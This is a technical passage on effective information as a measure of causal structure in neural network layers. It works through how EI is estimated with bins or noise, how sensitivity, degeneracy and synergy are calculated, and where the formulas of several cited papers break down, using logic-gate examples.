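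The problem does not arise when a whole system acts on itself. Hoel's network of six noiseless AND gates has 64 states both before and after each step. Its determinism coefficient is 1, its degeneracy coefficient is 0.59 and its EI is 2.43 bits out of a possible 6.

### Sufficiency and necessity

Philosophers have long described causes as sufficient or necessary for their effects. Comolatti and Hoel define both as matters of degree, for a cause c and an effect e:

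sufficiency = P(e | c)

necessity = 1 − P(e | C\c)

Here C\c stands for all possible causes other than c, weighted by the intervention distribution. A cause is fully sufficient if e always follows it and fully necessary if nothing else produces e. In the AND gate, every input state is fully sufficient for its output. The state with both inputs on is also fully necessary for the output to be on. The state with both inputs off has a necessity of 1/3 for the output to be off, because two of the other three states also give that output.

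Comolatti and Hoel compared over a dozen measures of causation from philosophy, psychology, statistics and other fields, and found that nearly all of them combine these two quantities. For instance, the philosopher Ellery Eells measured a cause by how much it raises the probability of its effect, P(e|c) − P(e|C\c), which equals sufficiency + necessity − 1. In the AND gate, this is 1 when both inputs are on and 1/3 when both are off. EI ranks the two states in the same order, with effect information of 2 bits and 0.415 bits respectively.

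Determinism extends sufficiency from a single effect to the whole distribution of effects, and degeneracy extends necessity inversely, so low degeneracy corresponds to high necessity. Both correspondences are loose. In M₃, each transition has a sufficiency of 1/4, but determinism is zero because four equally likely outcomes are as uncertain as possible. Degeneracy uses P(e|C), which includes c among the causes. M₁ and M₃ both have zero degeneracy, although the necessity of each transition is 1 in M₁ and 3/4 in M₃. Hoel's earlier thesis uses the terms differently, with "sufficient" for how well a state specifies its past causes and "necessary" for how well it specifies its future effects.

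Comolatti and Hoel applied measures of causal strength to a model with 16 states and varied its determinism and degeneracy. The measures peaked when determinism was high and degeneracy low, except for one that counts how many output bits change when a single input bit flips. This agreement is unsurprising, since most of the formulas compare P(e|c) with how often the effect happens otherwise, but it supports the view that a measure of causal strength should increase with determinism and decrease with degeneracy. It doesn't establish that subtracting degeneracy from determinism in bits is the right way to combine them.

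### Noiseless layers

An ordinary network layer is deterministic, so H(Y|X) is zero, determinism is complete, and

EI = H(Y), with uniform inputs

The EI of a noiseless layer is the entropy of its outputs when its inputs are random. If two noiseless layers have the same number of input states, their EI can differ only because one merges more input states than the other, or merges them less evenly.

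All noiseless layers have the same determinism, so Marrow and colleagues replace it with sensitivity, the sum of the EI of each connection in isolation. They define degeneracy as sensitivity minus EI, which differs from the definition in this section.

Noise reappears when a network contains random components, such as units that switch off at random. If the AND gate gives the wrong output 10% of the time, H(Y|X) rises to 0.469 bits and EI falls from 0.811 to 0.412 bits. Degeneracy, with the output states as the reference, also falls, from 0.189 to 0.119 bits. This happens because random errors make the two outputs more equally frequent, so a fall in degeneracy is not always an improvement.

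Sorting activations into bins can also create apparent noise. Suppose a unit turns on when its single input, which ranges from 0 to 1, exceeds 0.25. With two equal input bins, inputs in the lower bin turn the unit on half the time, so the binned matrix looks noisy and EI is 0.311 bits. With four bins, the threshold falls on a boundary, so the noise disappears and EI is 0.811 bits, even though the unit is the same.

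### The same split on data

Marrow and colleagues, who contrast EI with standard mutual information, credit it with capturing determinism and degeneracy. This suggests that standard mutual information does not capture them. But nothing in the derivation requires uniform inputs. For any input distribution,

I(X;Y) = [log₂ n − H(Y|X)] − [log₂ n − H(Y)]

Comolatti and Hoel accordingly define both coefficients for any intervention distribution. What changes is the meaning of the terms. M₂ shows this when some of its states are missing from the data:

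| Inputs to M₂ | Determinism coefficient | Degeneracy coefficient | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four states, equally often | 0.604 | 0.104 | 1 bit |
| Only 00 and 01, equally often | 0.208 | 0.208 | 0 bits |
| Only 10 and 11, equally often | 1 | 1 | 0 bits |

The transition matrix is the same in every row of the table, but the determinism coefficient ranges from 0.208 to 1 because the data determine which of the matrix's rows count. Uneven data can also make the degeneracy coefficient nonzero when the mechanism has no degeneracy. In M₁, no two states share an effect, yet the coefficient is 0.32 if one state makes up 70% of the data and the others 10% each, because uneven inputs produce uneven outputs. With uniform inputs, any unevenness in the outputs must come from the mechanism.

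Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) make the same point about EI as a whole in *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems*. They write EI, determinism and degeneracy as functions of the transition matrix alone, and observe that without the intervention, the effects of the mechanism cannot be separated from those of the input distribution. Standard mutual information therefore contains determinism and degeneracy, but measures them for a mechanism and a data set together.

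In a noiseless layer, this confusion affects only degeneracy, since determinism is complete on any data. The difference between the two measures is then

EI − I(X;Y) on data = H(Y) with uniform inputs − H(Y) on data

The AND gate has a degeneracy coefficient of 0.189 under uniform inputs, with its two output states as the reference. The coefficient is 1 on the data set in which the second input is never on, and 0 on the data set in which the inputs always agree.

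## Calculating effective information for a layer

The definition of EI averages over every state of a layer, but continuous units have infinitely many states. Marrow and colleagues therefore estimate it by sampling. For two connected layers, L₁ and L₂, their procedure amounts to six steps:

1. Fix a range of activations for every unit. Sigmoid units run from 0 to 1 and tanh units from −1 to 1. ReLU units have no upper limit, so the experimenter must choose one.
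2. Draw a value for each unit of L₁ uniformly from its range, independently of the other units.
3. Run the layer on these values to get the activations of L₂.
4. Divide each unit's range into k equal bins and replace each activation with the number of its bin. A joint state of a layer is the list of its units' bin numbers.
5. Repeat this for N samples, and count how often each joint state x of L₁, each joint state y of L₂ and each pair (x, y) occurs.
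6. Divide the counts by N to get frequencies p̂, and calculate

EI ≈ Σ p̂(x, y) log₂ [ p̂(x, y) / (p̂(x) p̂(y)) ]

Statisticians call this a plug-in estimate because it replaces the probabilities in the definition with observed frequencies. Marrow and colleagues used 10 million samples per measurement in their experiments on trained networks. Their software, deep-ei, uses 64 bins per unit by default.

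### The weight of a single connection

Marrow and colleagues first applied the procedure to one unit that feeds one other unit, with no bias. For all three activation functions, EI was low at small weights, rose to a peak and then declined. They report these peaks:

| Activation function | Weight with the highest EI |
|---|---|
| Sigmoid | e ≈ 2.718 |
| Tanh | coth(1) ≈ 1.313 |
| ReLU | 1 |

The ReLU peak is the easiest to explain. Suppose both units have a range from 0 to 1, divided into 8 bins, and the top bin also collects any output above 1. With a weight of 1, each input bin maps to its own output bin, and EI is 3 bits. With a weight of 1/2, every two input bins share one of the lower four output bins, and EI is 2 bits. With a weight of 2, the upper half of the inputs lands in the top bin, and EI is 1.72 bits. A negative weight always gives an output of 0, so EI is zero.

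A sigmoid unit loses information more gradually. At a weight of 0, its output is always 0.5. At a weight of e, the outputs spread from 0.5 to about 0.94. At a weight of 100, the output exceeds 0.99 for every input above 0.046, so more than 95% of the inputs have almost the same effect. This saturation led Marrow and colleagues to suggest that the most important weights in a network may not be the largest.

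The peak weights depend on the input range and the bias as well as the activation function. If the input ranged from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, the sigmoid's peak would move to half the weight, because the output depends only on the product of weight and input. With a bias of −w/2, a sigmoid unit of weight w behaves exactly like a tanh unit of weight w/4, apart from the scale of its input and output, so its peak would be at 4 × 1.313 ≈ 5.25.

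The number of bins changes the height of the curve but not its general shape. ReLU weights of 1 and 1/2 give 3 and 2 bits with 8 bins, and 6 and 5 bits with 64 bins. The difference is still 1 bit, but the ratio falls from 1.5 to 1.2, so EI values are comparable only if they are computed with the same number of bins.

### Why the measure needs bins or noise

If a noiseless layer never maps two inputs to the same output, its exact output determines every digit of the input. Real numbers have infinitely many digits, so the mutual information is infinite. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) describe this problem in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* for the information that a layer carries about a network's input. This information is infinite in a deterministic sigmoid or tanh network with continuous inputs. With a finite data set, it equals the entropy of the data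 for practically any weights, so training can't change it. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020) lists leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative sums by a small factor, among the other functions that make the information infinite for continuous inputs. EI has the same problem because the noise injected to measure it is continuous.

Marrow and colleagues reply that EI converges for a finite number of bins, which they say contradicts the idea that mutual information in a deterministic system is always infinite. But their values converge as the number of samples grows, which doesn't show that EI converges as the bins shrink. The ReLU connection with a weight of 1 has an EI of exactly log₂ k for k bins, which increases without limit by 1 bit each time k doubles. In *Causal Geometry*, a paper from the same month that shares an author with the network study, Chvykov and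 Hoel (2020) state that infinite precision leads to infinite information in deterministic continuous systems.

Bin width therefore determines how far apart two activations must be to count as different. On a data set of 4,096 inputs, Goldfeld and colleagues found that the measured information rose and fell during training when the bins were coarse, but stayed close to 12 bits, the entropy of the data, when they were fine. They conclude that the coarse measurements tracked how tightly the activations clustered. A change in binned EI can likewise mean that outputs have moved closer together relative to the bin width, even if the layer still maps every input to a different output.

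Networks with discrete activations avoid the choice. *Information Bottleneck* (2021) recommends low-precision networks because they have a finite number of states, so the mutual information can be calculated exactly. Such networks have another advantage for EI, because the experimenter knows the input distribution and can run every input state once instead of sampling. A layer with 20 binary inputs needs only 1,048,576 runs.

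The range the bins cover matters as much as their number, especially for ReLU. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes earlier work that binned all hidden activity between 0 and the largest activation any unit reached during training. The last ReLU layer largely determined that maximum, and when only a few activations are large, most others fall into the first bin. To avoid this, the paper places the bin edges according to the activations themselves, so that the bins fill more evenly.

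Fitting the bins to the outputs suits mutual information on data better than EI. If each of the k output bins held the same share of the outputs, a single sigmoid connection would have an EI of log₂ k at every positive weight, and the EI curve would lose its peak. The deep-ei documentation also warns against ranges that adapt to the outputs. Noise in a whole layer and noise in a single unit produce different output ranges, so the layer's EI and the sensitivity of its connections would be calculated with different bins.

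### Information that no cause produced

With too few samples, the plug-in estimate of information can be positive even for unrelated variables. Suppose two independent fair coins are each tossed twice. A quarter of the time, each coin lands heads once and tails once. Each coin then appears to predict the other perfectly, and the estimate is 1 bit. Otherwise the estimate is 0, so its average is 0.25 bits, although the true value is 0.

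For two independent variables with a and b equally likely states, the average error with many samples is approximately

(a − 1)(b − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits

With 256 bins each and a million samples, this bias is 0.047 bits. That is small for one pair, but it would add up to 42 bits over the 900 connections in a layer with 30 inputs and 30 outputs. With 8 bins each, the total would be 0.03 bits. The claim that every bit measured after a noise injection is causal therefore holds for exact probabilities but not for estimates from samples.

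Marrow and colleagues tested a 30-to-30 layer of this kind by varying all the inputs at random and adding up the information that each input shares with each output. The sum decreased as they added samples, as expected if much of the initial information is spurious. With enough bins, the sum settled near the same value regardless of the exact number of bins, but with 256 bins it could take millions of samples to settle. One of their solutions was to keep doubling the number of samples until another doubling would change the result by less than 5%. If the error halves with each doubling, as the approximation above implies, up to 10% of the reported value can still be spurious.

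For larger layers they extrapolated. They measured the sum at sample sizes s from 100,000 to 2 million, fitted the curve

A/sᵅ + C

and evaluated it at 10¹⁵ samples, where practically only the constant C remains.

Results from different numbers of bins agree for a single input and output, but not for the EI of a complete layer. When one input is paired with one output, the other 29 inputs act as noise, which keeps the information finite however small the bins are. The calculation for a complete noiseless layer includes every input, so none acts as noise, and the EI generally keeps growing as the bins shrink.

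Marrow and colleagues tested complete layers separately, with 8 bins per unit and up to 6 units per layer. As they added samples, the estimate first rose, then fell, and levelled off by 10 million. With few samples, almost every input state occurs only once, so the estimate doesn't reflect that one input bin can lead to several output bins, and it grows as more output states appear. With more samples, input states repeat with different outputs, and the estimate falls because it now includes the uncertainty that binning creates. Six units with 8 bins each have 262,144 joint states, so 10 million samples average about 38 per state.

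### Twenty-five inputs

The networks that Marrow and colleagues trained on images of digits have 25 inputs and 6 units in the first hidden layer. With 8 bins per unit, the inputs have 8²⁵ ≈ 3.8 × 10²² joint states. Among 10 million random samples, the chance that any state occurs twice is about one in a billion. If every sampled input is unique, the estimated entropy of the inputs is log₂ N, and so is the estimated joint entropy of inputs and outputs. They cancel:

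estimated EI = log₂ N + Ĥ(Y) − log₂ N = Ĥ(Y)

where Ĥ(Y) is the estimated entropy of the outputs. All the binning of the inputs has dropped out of the result.

Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, demonstrate the underlying problem using random binary vectors. With 1,000 samples, the plug-in estimate of entropy fell below the true value from around 7 or 8 units and levelled off at log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10 bits. They calculate that 10,000 samples suffice for about 2¹⁰ states. In the 25-input layer, the estimated input entropy can't exceed log₂ 10⁷ ≈ 23.3 bits, while the true value is 75 bits. The outputs are less of a problem, since 6 units with 8 bins each have at most 18 bits of entropy.

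The output entropy Ĥ(Y) still estimates a meaningful quantity, the mutual information between unbinned noise and binned outputs, because the exact input determines the output bins. In a narrow layer, the procedure bins the inputs too, and the EI it gives can differ widely from the output entropy. With two input bins, the unit with a threshold of 0.25 had an EI of 0.311 bits, but its output entropy is 0.811 bits. Leaving the inputs unbinned in every layer would make the values comparable across layers, and the experimenter would only have to count output states.

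The convergence curve can flatten despite this problem. The output entropy settles once there are many more samples than output states, but the inputs would not begin to repeat until more than 200 billion samples. By default, deep-ei uses a threshold to decide how many samples are enough, and such a rule can stop the sampling on this plateau. Marrow and colleagues caution that wider layers may need many more samples, and their convergence tests for complete layers don't extend to 25 inputs.

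### Gaussian noise instead of bins

Another way to keep EI finite is to add noise to the output. Let x be uniform on an interval of length L, and let y = f(x) + noise, where the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation ε. Then

EI = h(Y) − h(Y|X)

where h is differential entropy, the counterpart of entropy for continuous variables. Once x is known, only the noise is uncertain, so h(Y|X) = ln(ε√(2πe)). If the noise is small and f never gives two inputs the same output, h(Y) is close to ln L plus the average of ln |f′(x)|, because a function spreads its outputs out where it is steep. Yuan and colleagues give the resulting approximation, here with its terms regrouped:

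EI ≈ ln(L/√(2πe)) + E[ ln(|f′(x)|/ε) ]

The E on the right is the average over uniform inputs. The result is in nats, and dividing it by ln 2 ≈ 0.693 converts it to bits.

For f(x) = wx with L = 1, ε = 0.01 and w = 1, the formula gives ln(100/4.13) ≈ 3.19 nats, or 4.6 bits, equivalent to about 24 perfectly distinguishable levels. Doubling w or halving ε adds 1 bit. Effective information has no peak as w increases, because nothing limits the range of the output. With a sigmoid the peak returns, but at a weight of about 2.85 instead of e, so its exact position depends on whether the experimenter uses bins or noise.

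The formula fails when the signal is weak. Below a weight of about 0.04, it gives a negative value in this example, which mutual information can't have. It also fails when f folds its input, so that different inputs give the same output. The function |x| has a slope of 1 or −1 everywhere except at 0, so the formula can't distinguish it from x. But the output no longer reveals the sign of the input, which costs about 1 bit. ReLU fails in the opposite direction, since its slope is 0 for negative inputs and the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity. The following values are for inputs between −1/2 and 1/2, with ε = 0.01:

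| Function | EI by the formula | Actual EI |
|---|---|---|
| x | 4.6 bits | 4.6 bits |
| 2x | 5.6 bits | 5.6 bits |
| \|x\| | 4.6 bits | 3.6 bits |
| ReLU | minus infinity | 2.7 bits |

Researchers have to choose the noise level, just as they have to choose a bin size, but they can base the choice on how the network performs with noise. Goldfeld and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the hidden units of networks that classify handwritten digits, making it part of the networks' operation. The networks averaged about 50 validation errors without noise, 51 with a noise standard deviation of 0.1, 86 at 0.2, and about 2,200 at 0.5. A test like this sets an upper limit on reasonable noise but doesn't determine which value below that limit to use.

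Wide layers remain difficult even with noise. Goldfeld and colleagues note that the number of samples needed for a good estimate of the entropy of noisy activations grows exponentially with the number of units. In one of their examples, the theoretical guarantee required 4 billion samples, although 4 million were enough for an accurate estimate.

### Layers with several units

With several inputs and outputs, the Jacobian matrix J takes the place of the slope. Its entries are the rates at which each output changes with each input, and the absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which the layer stretches or shrinks a small volume of input states. Zhang and Liu (2022), in *Neural Information Squeezer for Causal Emergence*, use it to calculate EI for feedforward networks. For n inputs and n outputs, with inputs on intervals of length L and independent noise εᵢ on each output, the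 formula becomes

EI ≈ n ln(L/√(2πe)) + E[ ln |det J(x)| ] − Σ ln εᵢ

(Their Theorem 1 prints the variances of the noise where their logarithms belong, but a later equation in the paper has the logarithms.)

For an ordinary layer with weight matrix W and weighted sums zᵢ, the determinant splits into two parts:

ln |det J| = ln |det W| + Σ ln |f′(zᵢ)|

The slopes f′(zᵢ) are small where units saturate, and det W is small where the units of the next layer respond to nearly the same combination of inputs. A layer without activation functions isolates the effect of such overlap. Let

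y₁ = x₁ + c x₂ and y₂ = c x₁ + x₂

plus noise, with L = 1 and ε = 0.01. The determinant of W is 1 − c². With c = 0, the two connections are separate and the formula gives 9.2 bits, twice the value for one connection. With c = 0.8 it gives 7.7 bits.

At c = 1 the determinant is zero and the formula gives minus infinity, but the actual EI is about 5.8 bits because both outputs are still the sum x₁ + x₂, each with its own noise. This contradicts Zhang and Liu's statement that EI is approximately zero when the determinant is zero everywhere. A zero determinant means only that changing the input in some direction has no effect on the outputs. *SVD-based Causal Emergence for Gaussian Iterative Systems* (2025) defines a version of EI for linear systems with Gaussian noise that also covers matrices with zero determinant.

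Zhang and Liu compare systems of different sizes, but EI changes with the number of dimensions and grows without limit with L, which they take to be very large. They therefore divide EI by the number of dimensions and look only at differences between two systems, in which L cancels. A sigmoid layer doesn't need L to cancel, because its inputs from the previous sigmoid layer already have a range of length 1. Zhang and Liu's choice of noise doesn't work for hidden layers, because they set it to the network's prediction error on each output, and a hidden unit has no correct value from which to calculate an error.

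The determinant also requires as many outputs as inputs, so the formula can't handle the 25-to-6 layer at all.

### Causal geometry

Chvykov and Hoel add a second source of error, in the intervention itself. Their example is a dimmer switch whose setting θ, between 0 and 1, produces a brightness f(θ). The user sets the switch with an error of standard deviation δ, and the brightness has an error of standard deviation ε. If both errors are small and f doesn't bend too sharply,

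EI ≈ −½ ∫ ln[ 2πe( (ε/f′(θ))² + δ² ) ] dθ

With δ = 0, this is the Gaussian formula for L = 1. With δ = ε = 0.01 and f(θ) = θ, EI falls from 4.6 to 4.1 bits. A steeper response no longer increases EI without limit, because an output can't reveal the intended setting more precisely than the user can set it.

Among dimmers that run from 0 to 1, the one with a constant slope has the highest EI. When errors are small, a continuous dimmer carries more information than the 1 bit of an on/off switch. But in another example, restricting the dimmer to its two end positions increased EI once the errors were large enough. The intermediate settings had become hard to tell apart, but each still counted as much in the average as the useful settings at the ends.

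For systems with several parameters, Chvykov and Hoel measure distances between parameter values in two ways. The effect metric g measures how distinguishable the effects of two nearby values are, and the intervention metric h measures how precisely an experimenter can set one value instead of the other. In d dimensions, the geometric version of EI is

EI_g = ln[ V / (2πe)^(d/2) ] − average of ½ ln det(1 + g⁻¹h)

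V is the volume of the parameter space measured with h, or roughly the number of settings the experimenter can tell apart. The average is the information lost where interventions and effects don't match. For the dimmer, g = (f′/ε)², h = 1/δ² and V = 1/δ, which reproduces the previous formula.

This version shows which regions of the parameter space lose the most information, and it is often practical where calculating the exact EI takes too much computation. But it can be negative, especially where g is degenerate, so that some change of the parameters has no effect. A layer with more inputs than outputs always has such changes, so causal geometry doesn't solve the problem of the 25-to-6 layer. An experimenter who overwrites activations in software also makes practically no intervention error, so they would have to choose δ as well.

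### EI of the weight graph

A separate measure with the same name treats the network as a graph and needs no noise injection. Klein and Hoel devised it for networks in general, as Yuan and colleagues describe. It imagines a walker that moves at random from node to node, with probabilities given by the weights of the outgoing connections. If Wᵢ is the list of probabilities for leaving node i, then

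EI = H(average of the Wᵢ) − average of the H(Wᵢ)

In the graph version, effective information is the mutual information between the walker's present and next positions when it starts from each node equally often. The states are the units rather than the patterns of activation across them, so a layer with 25 inputs has 25 starting states. The noise-injection version has 8²⁵ with 8 bins per input.

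torch-foresight's *Effective Information* applies the graph version to neural networks. The weights of a network are not probabilities, so the software must convert them. One option replaces negative weights with 0 and divides the remaining weights of each unit by their sum. The other uses the softmax function, which turns any list of numbers into positive probabilities that sum to 1. (The documentation prints the difference between the two entropies correctly in one place and the wrong way round in another, where it would make EI negative.)

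The method used to convert weights to probabilities can determine the result. For example, a layer might have two input units and two output units, with a weight of 1 from each input to its own output and 0 otherwise. Dividing by the sum gives an EI of 1 bit, while softmax gives 0.16 bits because it assigns each missing connection a probability of 0.27. Multiplying all the weights by 100 leaves the first value unchanged and raises the softmax value to almost 1 bit, whereas EI measured by injecting noise into sigmoid units would fall sharply because the units saturate. The graph version ignores activation functions, and dividing by the sum also discards every inhibitory connection. The graph version describes how the weights are distributed among the units, and its values are not estimates of the EI measured by noise injection.

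## Single connections and joint effects within a layer

The EI of a complete layer is a single number, so it doesn't show how much each connection contributes or how much of the effect depends on several inputs acting together. Marrow and colleagues therefore compare EI with two sums of the mutual information between each input unit i and each output unit j. The sums differ in the values the other inputs take during each measurement.

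For sensitivity, the experimenter randomises one input unit at a time:

sensitivity = Σ I(i;j) under do(i uniform), with the other inputs at 0

The formula in the paper leaves the state of the other inputs open, but the documentation of deep-ei specifies that they output 0.

For EI_parts, the experimenter randomises all the inputs simultaneously and independently, as for EI, but still measures one input and one output at a time:

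EI_parts = Σ I(i;j) under do(all inputs uniform)

Comparing each sum with EI gives two further quantities:

layer degeneracy = sensitivity − EI

feedforward integrated information = EI − EI_parts

Marrow and colleagues intend layer degeneracy, which is distinct from the degeneracy of a transition matrix, to measure the information lost because connections overlap. Feedforward integrated information is meant to measure what the inputs convey jointly but not individually. In Tononi's theory, integrated information is normally zero in a feedforward network because nothing feeds back, and calculating it requires a search through all the ways of dividing the system. Calculating the feedforward version requires only EI and one term per connection (150 for a layer with 25 inputs and 6 outputs).

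### Three small mechanisms

No single sigmoid or ReLU unit can compute the XOR of two binary inputs, but two successive layers can, and deep-ei can treat successive layers as one. If one input stays at 0, the output equals the other, so each connection carries 1 bit in isolation and the sensitivity is 2 bits. When both inputs are random, neither alone shares information with the output, so EI_parts is 0, although EI is 1 bit.

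When one input to the AND gate is held at 0, the output stays off whatever the other input does, so the sensitivity to that other input is 0. When both inputs are random, the output has 0.811 bits of entropy, and knowing one input reduces this to 0.5 bits. Each connection therefore contributes 0.311 bits, so EI_parts is 0.623 bits, while EI is 0.811 bits.

The third mechanism has one binary input unit and two output units that copy it. Each connection carries 1 bit, so sensitivity and EI_parts are both 2 bits. But the two outputs always have the same value, so EI is only 1 bit.

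The last column of the table gives the uncertainty about the inputs that remains once all the outputs are known. All values are in bits.

| Mechanism | Sensitivity | EI | EI_parts | Layer degeneracy | Integrated information | Remaining uncertainty about the inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AND | 0 | 0.811 | 0.623 | −0.811 | 0.189 | 1.189 |
| One unit copied twice | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

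### The causal plane

Marrow and colleagues track layers during training by plotting layer degeneracy against sensitivity in what they call the causal plane. EI is sensitivity minus layer degeneracy, so it is zero on the diagonal where the two are equal. They call this line the nullcline. A layer that moves parallel to the diagonal keeps the same EI, and a layer whose sensitivity rises faster than its degeneracy gains EI. Since EI can't be negative, no layer can have more degeneracy than sensitivity.

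The XOR gate and the copied unit lie at the same point in this plane, with a sensitivity of 2 bits and a degeneracy of 1 bit, and only EI_parts distinguishes them. The XOR gate's output depends entirely on the combination of its inputs and leaves half of the information about them unknown. The copied unit has only one input, which its outputs reveal completely.

The AND gate has a negative degeneracy because its sensitivity is lower than its EI. According to the EI Research Group's companion page to the study, *Examining the causal structures of artificial neural networks using information theory*, EI does not exceed sensitivity when the bins are small enough. This is plausible for dense layers without biases, like those in the study. As the bins shrink, the information in each noiseless connection grows. Because a dense layer usually has more connections than inputs or outputs, sensitivity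 eventually exceeds EI.

Biases can prevent this. Suppose a ReLU unit has two inputs between 0 and 1, weights of 1 and a bias of −1:

y = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

If either input is 0, the output is 0, so the sensitivity is zero however small the bins are. When both inputs are random, the output is positive half the time. If 8 bins divide the output's range from 0 to 1 and the inputs remain unbinned, EI is about 1.93 bits.

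In wide layers, sensitivity can be much larger than EI. A sigmoid connection without a bias uses only half of the output range when the other inputs are 0, so with 8 bins it carries at most 2 bits. A 25-to-6 layer has 150 connections, so its sensitivity can be up to 300 bits, whereas its EI can't exceed the 18 bits that six output units can hold. On a plot whose axes cover this range, a layer can appear close to the diagonal even if its EI is near the maximum.

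### Layer degeneracy and recovery of the inputs

According to Marrow and colleagues, layer degeneracy measures how well the source of a perturbation can be reconstructed from the layer's output, and a layer is degenerate if the reconstruction is poor. Conditional entropy already measures this: for joint inputs X and joint outputs Y, H(X|Y) = H(X) − EI. Combining this with the definition of layer degeneracy gives

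layer degeneracy = H(X|Y) + sensitivity − H(X)

Layer degeneracy therefore equals the uncertainty about the source only if sensitivity equals the entropy of the inputs. Both are 2 bits for the XOR gate. For the AND gate, layer degeneracy is 2 bits too low, and for the copied unit it is 1 bit too high. The simplest counterexample is a layer whose weights are all zero, where sensitivity, EI and layer degeneracy are all zero but the output carries no information about the input.

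The copied unit also shows that a layer can be degenerate without overlapping input weights, since each output receives only one connection. If the unit fed ten outputs instead of two, layer degeneracy would rise from 1 bit to 9 bits without any loss of information. Marrow and colleagues note that sensitivity equals EI when each unit receives only one unique input, which is correct if "unique" means that no two outputs share an input.

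Sensitivity also depends on the value at which the experimenter holds the other inputs. An OR gate is an AND gate with the labels 0 and 1 swapped, so the two have the same EI and the same EI_parts. But when one input of an OR gate is held at 0, the output copies the other input. The OR gate therefore has a sensitivity of 2 bits and a layer degeneracy of 1.189 bits, compared with 0 and −0.811 bits for the AND gate. If the other input were held at 1 instead, the two gates would swap sensitivities. The activation function matters too, because holding an input at 0 puts it at the bottom of a sigmoid unit's range but in the middle of a tanh unit's.

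### Joint effects on one target

EI_parts doesn't depend on such a baseline, because all the inputs vary. Yang and colleagues use the same kind of comparison in Partial Effective Information Decomposition, but they subtract the individual effects on one target from the joint effect on that same target. For a target T and inputs X₁ to Xₙ,

joint remainder = EI(X₁, …, Xₙ → T) − Σ EI(Xᵢ → T)

All the inputs are random in every term. The target can be a single output unit or a whole layer, but it must be the same in every term. Yang and colleagues call the remainder synergy and prove in their first theorem that it is never negative for discrete variables.

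The proof relies on the independence of the inputs. When the experimenter randomises them independently, their joint entropy is the sum of their individual entropies. Each EI can be written as the entropy of the inputs minus their entropy once T is known. After the subtraction, the first parts cancel:

joint remainder = Σ H(Xᵢ|T) − H(X₁, …, Xₙ|T)

Individual entropies always add up to at least the joint entropy, so the remainder can't be negative. It is zero only if the inputs are still independent once the target T is known, so it measures how much knowing T makes the inputs depend on one another.

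When the AND gate's output is off, three input states are equally likely. Each input then has 0.918 bits of entropy, but the pair has 1.585 bits, 0.252 bits less than the sum. When the output is on, both inputs are known. Since the output is off three quarters of the time, the joint remainder is 0.75 × 0.252 ≈ 0.189 bits. In the XOR gate, knowing the output leaves each input completely uncertain on its own, but each input then determines the other, so the joint remainder is the full 1 bit.

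A joint remainder can arise in a linear unit as well as in a logic gate. If the unit adds two binary inputs, the sum is 0, 1 or 2, and EI is 1.5 bits. Each input alone shares 0.5 bits of information with the sum, which leaves a remainder of 0.5 bits. When the sum is 1, exactly one input is on, so learning either input reveals the other.

The remainder also depends on what counts as one input. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with three binary inputs and the target

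T = (X₁ AND X₂) XOR X₃

EI is 1 bit. X₃ alone accounts for 0.189 bits, and X₁ and X₂ each account for none on their own, which leaves a remainder of 0.811 bits. If X₂ and X₃ count as a single input, that pair has an EI of 0.5 bits and the remainder falls to 0.5 bits. The difference of 0.311 bits is the remainder within the pair. The second theorem states that remainders always add up in this way when a group is divided further. Since no remainder can be negative, the total is largest when every unit counts separately. Yang and colleagues treat X₁ as a system and the other two inputs as its environment, and call the 0.5-bit remainder between them flexibility, a term they take from Yang, Pan and Zhang's *Quantifying system-environment synergistic information by effective information decomposition* (2025).

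The remainder is also non-negative for continuous variables with finite entropies, because the inequality behind the proof still holds. Yang and colleagues say they can't guarantee this, but their caution is needed only for estimates. Their estimator fits Gaussian distributions to a few powers and products of the inputs, and they attribute small negative values to limited samples or a poor fit.

### Redundancy between independent inputs

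Calling the remainder synergy assumes that independent inputs have no redundant information about the target. In a partial information decomposition, the information that one input carries alone consists of its unique part and the redundant part. Subtracting both individual values from the total removes the redundant part twice, so for two inputs

joint remainder = synergy − redundancy

The theorem therefore guarantees that two independent inputs have at least as much synergy as redundancy under any such decomposition, but it doesn't show that the redundancy is zero.

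Wibral, Priesemann and colleagues (2015), in *Partial Information Decomposition as a Unified Approach*, report that three established decompositions give the AND gate 0.311 bits of redundant information, 0.5 bits of synergy and no unique information. Yang and colleagues assign 0.311 bits of unique information to each input and 0.189 bits to synergy. Both decompositions add up to 0.811 bits. *Unique Information via Dependency Constraints* (2017) reports that every method available at the time gave the AND gate some redundancy.

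These values are based on the idea that if either input is off, that alone shows the output is off. Harder, Salge and Polani (2012), in *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information*, call this mechanistic redundancy because it comes from the mechanism. Source redundancy, by contrast, is already present as mutual information between the inputs. Randomising the inputs independently removes source redundancy, but whether it removes all redundancy depends on how redundancy is defined.

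*Shared Information* (Bertschinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2012) defends the idea that independent variables can share information about a target. If two people each see one of two independent coins and both coins show tails, each person knows that the coins don't both show heads, although neither knows what the other saw. The paper suggests that a reasonable measure might assign log₂(4/3) ≈ 0.415 bits to this case, because the shared knowledge reduces four possibilities to three.

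Yang and colleagues derive zero redundancy from a set of axioms that includes a chain rule. The rule states that the redundancy about two targets is the redundancy about the first, plus the redundancy about the second once the first is known. A further axiom, identity, states that the redundancy of two inputs about the pair they form equals their mutual information. These axioms contradict each other, as the XOR gate shows. Let R(T) be the redundancy of the inputs about the output T. Applying the chain rule to the inputs and the output in both orders gives

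R(X₁,X₂) + R(T | X₁,X₂) = R(T) + R(X₁,X₂ | T)

On the left, the first term is 0 because the inputs are independent, and the second is 0 because the inputs together determine T. On the right, X₁ determines X₂ once T is known, so by identity the last term is 1 bit. R(T) would then have to be −1 bit, which contradicts the derivation's assumption that redundancy is never negative.

Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026) prove in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* that no measure of redundancy can satisfy both the chain rule and the framework's basic axioms, even with only two inputs. They count at least 19 approaches to the decomposition and find no consensus on which is best. Bertschinger and colleagues, who proposed the chain rule for redundancy, had already noted that none of the measures they discussed satisfied it.

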